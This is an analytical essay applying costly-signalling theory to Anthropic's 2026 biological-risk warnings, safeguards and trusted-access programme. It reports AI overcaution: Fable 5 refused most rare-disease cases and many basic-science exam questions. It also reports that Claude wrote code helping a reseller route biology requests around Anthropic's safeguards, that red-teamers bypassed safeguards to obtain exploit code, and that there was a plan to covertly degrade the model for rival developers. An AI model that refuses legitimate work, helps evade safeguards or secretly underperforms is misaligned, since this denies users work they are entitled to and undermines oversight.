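The argument uses the idea of a costly signal, which the economist Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence asked how an employer can pick out good workers when every applicant claims to be good. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one is worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 in money and effort, and the able worker half as much.

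Suppose the employer asks for 1.5 units of education. An able worker can spend 0.75 to raise their pay by 1, so they get the education. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't. The employer can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught nobody anything. If the employer asked for only 0.8 units, both would get the education and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

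Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make, such as "I'm a good worker." A listener has little reason to believe such statements when the speaker gains from being believed.

Spending on safeguards is evidence that a company believes its warning only if the safeguards cost more than the company gains from giving the warning. Suppose the publicity from a biological warning is worth $50 million. If the safeguards cost $20 million, the company would come out ahead even if it didn't believe the warning. If they cost $80 million, it would lose $30 million, so it would go ahead only if it valued preventing an attack at more than that. Nobody has measured how much companies gain from these warnings.

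In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, an interested company's warning moved the reader only from 0.3 to 0.39. If an insincere firm would warn at the higher price only with probability 0.3, instead of 0.6, the result is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

This calculation assumes that only insincere companies raise false alarms. A company whose staff have wrongly convinced themselves that every new model is dangerous will willingly bear the cost of warning about it. Because it warns about dangerous and harmless models alike, readers can't use its warnings to tell which models are dangerous, however much it spends. A company's spending can show that it believes its warning, but not that the warning is accurate. Anthropic's spending therefore can't refute Yann LeCun's charge that its leaders have deluded themselves.

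The company must also have chosen to take the loss. If a government shuts down a product against its maker's wishes, the loss is not evidence of what the maker believed, unless the maker knew of that risk and went ahead anyway.

### The price of ASL-3

Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it expected "only moderate compute overhead".

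Anthropic had described its first system in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). According to *Exstill* (2026), which collects the published figures, the system cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of real requests. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic estimated a much smaller increase in computing, of roughly 1%.

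*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a light classifier screens the traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a stronger one. The system needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation used and refused 0.05% of requests.

The sums are small for a company of Anthropic's size. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone on running models with classifiers, 1% would be $90 million, or about half a percent of its revenue in that period. The true figure is lower because the $9 billion also covers training. A company that cared only about its reputation with hospitals and banks might think the money well spent.

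Anthropic chose this cost, starting work on the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them under the company's policy. It had promised such safeguards in 2023, before it knew how cheap classifiers would become, and that promise is better evidence of sincerity than the amount it eventually spent. Tighter security for the model's weights is weaker evidence, since the weights are the company's most valuable property and it would want to protect them anyway.

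OpenAI runs similar screening but has published less about its cost. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI acknowledges that one form of monitoring on its GPT-6 Astra model uses a lot of computing, but that monitoring checks for misbehaviour by the model and is unrelated to biology.

### Fable 5 and ordinary biology

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 affected customers much more. When the model came out on 9 June 2026, its classifiers caught nearly every question about biology and were meant to pass it to an older, weaker Claude model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it did this intentionally, knowing it would frustrate legitimate users. It explains that harmful and useful biology are hard to tell apart because, for instance, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

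Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues measured the effect in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), before the company loosened the safeguards. They gave Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 eight sets of medical and biological questions. Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions in six of the sets. On the text questions, none of the other models refused more than 0.4%.

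One set of questions imitates the US medical licensing examination. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of it and scored 79.7%, the worst of the four models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, a little better than the others. Most of the questions it missed were ones that all three other models got right, so difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Almost all the refused questions came from the examination's basic science part.

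Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases in a set on rare diseases. Many of these described children with inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the request more neutrally, the model still refused about nine in ten. They also found no sign that a weaker model had stepped in, since Anthropic's system listed Fable 5 as the model that handled the question in all 1,945 refusals across the study. Many of the replies were empty, so at least some customers who connected their own software to the model got no answer.

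On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and help with coursework, but it still blocks a large share of questions on virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research.

Anthropic's blocks on biology questions are the best evidence that it believes its biological warnings. Nobody ordered it to block medical exam questions, and doing so made its flagship model look worse than GPT-5 on a standard test. The blocks also made the product least useful to the customers most likely to be impressed by a warning about biology, such as drug companies. A company that was merely advertising could have blocked a few alarming topics and still got the publicity.

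Two things weaken this evidence. First, Anthropic's alternative to broad blocks was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built better ones. The broad blocks lost the company some biology business it would have had by selling the model without them, but they let it gain all its other business sooner than if it had waited. Customers who use Claude mainly for programming would hardly have noticed the blocks. Second, Anthropic has not published what the blocks cost it in sales.

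Much of the burden also fell on other people. The anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux in June complained that the blocks stopped users asking about their own health or their undergraduate courses, and feared that governments would require the same blocks on every new model. Anthropic doesn't bear the harm to a student who can't get an answer, and only the harm that a company bears itself can signal what it believes.

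### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department imposed the year's most conspicuous loss on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, it sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular firm that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter barred any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented.

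Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after about 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A group of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

The government never published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said at the time that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic said that much weaker models could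 do the same.

This is mostly Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the problem look small. But the account is consistent with how the dispute ended, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Semafor likewise reported that the White House was worried about users getting round the model's guardrails. None of these accounts mentions pathogens, so the order probably concerned cyberattacks, and it would be a mistake to attribute the 18 days to the biological warnings.

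Critics say that Anthropic brought the order on itself. In an essay published shortly after the launch, Amodei compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that posed unacceptable risks. The anonymous biologist thinks the company should have foreseen that the government would act on this. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), similarly said that a company that builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. Fortune's AI editor thinks there is a case that different political messaging could have avoided the crisis (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*).

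They may be right about the general mood. In April Anthropic said publicly that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and in June it released a model built on the same technology. But Amodei had asked for a decision based on an outside assessment, and the letter arrived without one. The company was already in court with the same administration over a Pentagon contract, so hostility may have mattered as much as alarm. If any of its warnings prompted the order, it was much more likely the ones about hacking than the ones about biology.

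Anthropic's expectations matter in judging its sincerity. No government had used export controls this way before, so until June the company probably gave little thought to losing its best product over its own rhetoric. Since June it has known that its warnings carry this risk, which makes the September judgement on Mythos 5's successor, which repeated the biological concern, slightly better evidence of sincerity than the June one.

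A warning in a prospectus, by contrast, protects the company that gives it, because a company that leaves out a known risk may face lawsuits from shareholders later. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation warns that people could use AI to design biological weapons, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, an expert on flotations at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a great many. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought the filing played the danger down. That would be some evidence against the theory that danger attracts investors, since a prospectus is written for them.

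The damage from the suspension seems to have been modest. Kahn reported that it made customers, especially in Europe, wary of relying on American models, and that more American companies were talking about open-weight models. Semafor pointed out that it is hard to take a company public while one of its key products is off the market. But FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecast of about $1.1 trillion, and in November investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar securities.

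### Publishing results that don't help

A company that wants to frighten people can also weaken its own message by publishing evidence that the danger is smaller than they think. OpenAI published such evidence in January 2024, in a study that found no significant uplift from GPT-4.

Anthropic offers a smaller example, a 2024 laboratory pilot in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but with eight participants it could hardly have found any. Anthropic disclosed the result in its September 2025 defence of its biological concerns. Because everyone had done surprisingly well, including those without Claude, the company also raised the alarming possibility that a lack of hands-on skill is not much of an obstacle. It admitted that the tasks were fairly basic, and the pilot supports that idea no better than its opposite.

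Paying for the larger trial of 153 novices is better evidence of good faith, because a company that knew its warnings were empty would have taken a foolish risk by funding the study most likely to show it. Anthropic announced in the same article that it was co-sponsoring the trial, months before the results came out. The researchers had fixed their main measure in advance, so the sponsors couldn't pick a more favourable one when it showed no benefit.

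The risk was limited, though, because a finding of uplift would have supported the companies' warnings, and a finding of no uplift is useful to a company facing a lawsuit or a strict new law.

### Growth and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's critics can point out that its revenue has grown rapidly despite these costs. Its annualised revenue was above $47 billion when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, and Khaleej Times reports that it had reached $81 billion by the end of October. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, up 1,300% on a year earlier.

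Anthropic might have grown faster without its safeguards, so its growth doesn't show that they cost it no revenue. Revenue rose 47% between the second quarter and the third, which thezvi considered slow by Anthropic's standards. He attributed this partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and partly to a new rule that Anthropic would keep records of all Fable 5 use for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. Anthropic said it needed the records to catch people getting round its safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* suggests that the company will eventually train models on them, although Anthropic said it would not. So the rule may be a safeguard that drives customers away or a first step towards collecting valuable data, and lost revenue would be consistent with either.

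Stratechery argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety claims and that the resulting policies also happen to be good for business, which it calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". This explanation fits most of the evidence. One of its examples, unrelated to biology, is Anthropic's original plan to make Fable 5 secretly less useful to people building rival language models, which the company justified on safety grounds. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it would have cost the company almost nothing while hindering its competitors. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened. The biology blocks look much more like a sacrifice by comparison.

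Anthropic's most expensive promise was in its safety policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, when Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that halted its best model while its rivals carried on could lose its place in the market, and publicity would not make up for that loss. Keeping the promise would therefore have been very strong evidence that the company's warnings were sincere. Dropping it weakens the case for their sincerity, though it doesn't prove them insincere.

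Anthropic can reasonably argue that if it paused alone, a less careful company might build the same dangerous model a few months later, leaving the world no safer. Someone who sincerely feared biological attacks could therefore refuse to pause alone and still want everyone to pause together. Amodei made a similar case in September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if its rivals do too.

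But an insincere company would say exactly the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that a pledge to slow down only if every other leading laboratory verifiably does so will never have to be kept, because one of them will always refuse. Its author admits he can't prove that this was the intention or that the warnings are marketing. In Spence's terms, the pledge is weak evidence of sincerity until the condition is met, because it requires no sacrifice before then. Letting evaluators in requires some sacrifice now, so it is better evidence, though a pause would have required far more.

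Anthropic may also recover some of the revenue it loses to the biology blocks. Its vetted partners already use Mythos 5 without them, and it has since opened a programme that gives approved life scientists looser safeguards. Drug companies whose virology questions Fable 5 blocks have a reason to apply. If those customers bring in enough money, the public blocks could hurt Anthropic less than they hurt the biologists it doesn't approve.

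## Developers deciding who may do biology with AI

A biologist who applies to Anthropic for looser safeguards is asking a company for permission to do part of their research. This is private gatekeeping, in which a company rather than a regulator decides which research may go ahead. Unlike regulatory capture, it needs no law, because a company can refuse a scientist under its terms of service without publishing its reasons or hearing an appeal. People could therefore object to AI companies' power over biology even if the companies had never influenced legislation.

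Companies often choose their customers. Firms that sell synthetic DNA, for example, mostly decide for themselves whom to supply, and scientists tolerate this. An AI company that restricts access controls only its own product, whereas a captured regulator can bind a whole industry. A biologist whom Anthropic turns down can still use a rival's chatbot or an open specialised model such as Evo 2. The company's power would grow if closed models pulled far ahead of everything else or if a law removed the open alternatives, so regulatory capture could make gatekeeping much more serious.

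### How trusted access works

In June 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and promised a broader trusted access programme "soon". OpenAI was already giving vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners unrestricted use of its cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In biology, OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind only to selected parties.

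Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program on 1 September in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 passes questions about life-sciences research to Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Programme participants can put those questions to Mythos 5.1, which keeps all its other safeguards, such as those on hacking. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. At launch, it had already enrolled the first participants, and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The launch post gives no criteria for approval and doesn't mention a way to appeal.

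Life scientists can now apply for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approved users pay $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) they send and $40 per million the model writes. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 at launch, so Anthropic doesn't seem to charge extra for the looser safeguards.

A drug company may worry more about its data, because Anthropic's policy of keeping records for 30 days also applies to Mythos by default. Some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for biologists. It is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure, which would remove much of this concern.

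Anthropic has also built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and said in June that it would start drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*. The chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic says it will work on diseases that the industry finds financially unattractive, and that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Even so, applicants may have to describe unpublished research to a company that could one day compete with them.

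Government officials have also helped decide who gets access. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Congress has passed no law on how to make these decisions, and a rejected scientist might not know whether to complain to Anthropic or to the Commerce Department.

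Some people who don't sell AI models also support restricted access. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, the former NIST evaluator now at RAND, proposes "tiered systems of access" that would let legitimate scientists use the biological data most open to misuse. She also wants large public projects to produce more data. Axios points out that restricting public data could slow science.

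Most of the people rejected by even careful vetting would be innocent. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply to a programme and five of them are working on weapons. The vetting catches four of the five and wrongly rejects only 2% of everyone else. The company then turns away 204 people, about 200 of whom have done nothing wrong. Rejecting them may be justified to stop the four, but an appeal process would be important, because nearly everyone who used it would deserve to win.

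The company's incentives could make these errors worse. Newspapers would blame Anthropic for an attack that Claude had assisted, but few people would notice a paper published a year late. Anthropic might also take more care over an application from a large drug company than one from a small university laboratory, because the drug company could bring it more business.

Anthropic already assesses biologists in another scheme, which gives scientists free use of Claude worth up to $50,000 per project. Under Anthropic's rules, every application undergoes a biosecurity assessment, and all decisions are "final and binding". Those terms are ordinary for a gift, but a regulator normally has to give reasons that a court can review.

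### The five cases of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which gives evidence for its view that access should depend on who is asking. The report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, mostly activities such as hacking, fraud and surveillance. The biology section describes five cases of researchers whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. It called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm.

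| Research | Route to Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for work on chikungunya virus, planned at a military institute | A reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu and how it adapts to mammals | US servers that hid the user's location | Blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones |
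| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Let Claude Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules for painkillers and other drugs | An account in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve | Mostly let the work through |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | An account in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve | Mostly let the work through |

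The first two cases involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can help scientists prepare vaccines or recognise a dangerous natural strain, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes to remove could also help someone who wanted to keep or strengthen them.

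Anthropic estimated that Claude gave the bird flu researcher little uplift, mostly clerical help with data and with planning studies. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's software blocked the requests, but the platform's operator regained access within days of the ban. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the job as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

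Getting round the regional block is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude where these researchers worked, so any scientist there who wanted to use it had to evade the block, whatever their field. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Getting round the biological safeguards is more suspicious, though a scientist who thinks a filter is too strict would do that too. The toxin researcher's behaviour is the hardest to explain innocently, because this person told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports.

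Anthropic argues that an innocent appearance proves little. It cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed their work was basic or defensive. The history is relevant, but a developer that relies on it too heavily leaves scientists no way to show that their work is harmless, because even a sincere scientist may have been deceived by their superiors.

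Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate good uses of advanced biology from bad ones, because someone developing a painkiller and someone developing a poison can ask the same question about a toxin. It therefore called trusted access "the only safe way" to offer such abilities. It wrote that other developers had taken "analogous steps", but didn't name OpenAI or Google DeepMind or give details of their programmes.

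The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. Filters let through most of the toxin work. But vetting works only if it keeps outsiders out, and these researchers reached Claude through resellers and false identities. Someone in a banned region who was determined to evade the rules could use Opus 5 for an hour, while an honest scientist there had no legitimate access. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. The tightest restrictions may have worked better, or Anthropic may not have detected the people who got past them.

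### What scientists made of the cases

Kristian Andersen, a co-author of a much-disputed 2020 paper on the origin of the virus behind COVID-19, told the journal Science that much of the work was basic research. He worried that companies such as Anthropic could decide which research was too dangerous and then "just shut it down". He objects to a company making that judgement, so his complaint would apply even if Anthropic had judged all five cases correctly.

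The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes a column for the campaign group Biosafety Now, disagrees with Andersen. He has long opposed gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, and he points out that the US government bars federal funding for work like the chikungunya project. He is glad that a company with something to lose has raised the alarm, and he doesn't trust academics to police one another, since many of them defended earlier risky experiments. He also complains that nobody Science interviewed mentioned that the researchers had hidden their identities.

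Andersen and Wain-Hobson are partly addressing different questions. "Basic" describes why scientists do research, and research done out of pure curiosity can still create a dangerous virus. But Wain-Hobson's argument from concealment is weaker than he thinks, because the regional blocks gave all of these scientists a reason to hide.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence that the country had such a programme. Wain-Hobson replies that the researchers didn't want anyone to identify them. That is true, but Anthropic evidently knew a good deal about some of their institutions and chose not to publish it. Naming innocent scientists could have put them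 in danger, as the company says, and it gave information about the first case to government authorities. But withholding the details also prevents the people best qualified to check its suspicions from doing so.

Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no case in the report that researchers could not have managed without AI. The five cases can't show whether he is right because, like the 2023 experiments, they include no comparison with people working without a chatbot. A virologist could write a grant application without AI, for example, but it would take longer than an hour. But Eloit also said that AI puts these methods within reach of more people, and that the risk of AI finding new ways to make a pathogen more harmful was "very real".

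Kevin Esvelt, an MIT geneticist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that the cases were not evidence of an imminent attack. He was "very, very worried" about a combination of AI that speeds up advanced biology, drug and vaccine supplies that depend on foreign raw materials, declining trust in public health agencies and growing scepticism about vaccines. Only the first of these involves AI companies, so restricting Claude would not change the other three.

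### The anonymous biologist's complaint

A company that decides who may do biology with AI also needs to understand biology, and the anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux in June 2026 had already questioned whether Anthropic does. In the post, the biologist argues that anyone who wants special restrictions on a technology has to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. Anthropic keeps its biological weapons tests private, so the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that the company lets outsiders inspect.

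The author found several apparent mistakes. One problem requires identifying the human organ a dataset came from, although the genes are clearly a mouse's. Another misnames a species. In two others the samples fall in suspiciously neat order, and when the author gave these problems to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, it gave different answers. The author admits to not having verified every problem and to being a "nonprofessional in the field", presumably the analysis of genetic data.

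Anyone who applies for access to the benchmark can check these criticisms. They show carelessness in one public test but are much weaker evidence about the private tests, which other people may have built with more care. Still, a company that asks readers to trust its private tests should expect them to judge it by its public ones.

The author's interests are harder to assess. Mechanize, the sponsor, builds the simulated tasks that AI laboratories use to train programming agents, so it gains from rapid AI development. The post cites two of Mechanize's own essays to argue that technology advances gradually, which would make pre-emptive regulation unnecessary. That part of the argument comes from an interested party. But Mechanize has no obvious stake in whether a chatbot answers questions about viruses.

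The post's complaint about blanket refusals is weaker now that Anthropic has loosened its blocks and opened the Life Sciences Verification Program. Andersen doesn't want a company to decide what is dangerous, while the biologist mainly fears what an alarmed government would do.

### Advertising, lobbying and disclosure

Anthropic's report on misuse came out at a convenient time. WDBO pointed out that Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn and that one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had announced his resignation two days before the report's release. The report is 154 pages long and follows similar reports from 2025, so Anthropic can't have written it in response to Coxon, but it could have chosen which day to publish it.

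Anthropic's announcement of the Life Sciences Verification Program on 1 September is more telling, because nine days later the company told the public that such programmes were the only safe way to sell advanced biology. In the launch post, Anthropic had also boasted that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 chosen targets worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Altman's joke about the bomb and the bunker fits this sequence better than it fits any of Anthropic's earlier biological warnings. The report also defends keeping customers' data, a policy that had annoyed business customers, by describing how the chikungunya platform hid behind a service that kept none.

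The report is a poor advertisement for Claude's power, though. Anthropic rated the uplift in the bird flu case as limited, admitted that its filters had missed most of the toxin work, and disclosed that Claude had helped build a way round Anthropic's safeguards. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". Some press coverage was less careful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed.

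Anthropic did not use the biology cases to ask for a particular law. It recommended that developers check users' accounts and institutions, keep some data and run trusted access programmes, all of which it already does. But if advanced biology capabilities are safe only when users are vetted, nobody can safely publish the weights of a model that has them. A legislator who accepted this argument would have a reason to stop such releases, although Amodei denies ever advocating a ban on open weights. This implication is the best evidence in the report for the charge that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation.

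Volz reports that Anthropic named China, Russia and Yemen as the countries behind its conventional weapons cases. It withheld the countries in its biology cases, where naming an adversary would have been most useful to anyone lobbying Congress, though the phrase "adversarial state institutions" hints at which countries they were.

Anthropic could have told governments and other AI companies about the cases in private, as it did with the first one. Other people would then not have learned that scientists routinely reach restricted models through resellers, or that a filter can't distinguish a drug project from a weapons project, and Koblentz and Andersen would have had nothing to criticise. A user on X, quoted by The National (2026), complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is true of the published cases, but a private briefing would have been even harder to verify.

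Anthropic could make its decisions easier to verify by letting a few independent biosecurity experts examine the full records in confidence and report whether they agree with those decisions. It could also publish how many biologists apply to its programme, how many it rejects and how many of those it later readmits, without revealing anything about a pathogen.

Tom Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the government more involved. He told Bettelheim and Owens, for *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026), that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national-security risks. Such reviews now depend on voluntary consultations between companies and officials. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take them on. But reviewing a model before release doesn't settle which scientists may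 use it afterwards. To answer Andersen, the government would also have to set the criteria for access and hear appeals, leaving the companies to run the checks.
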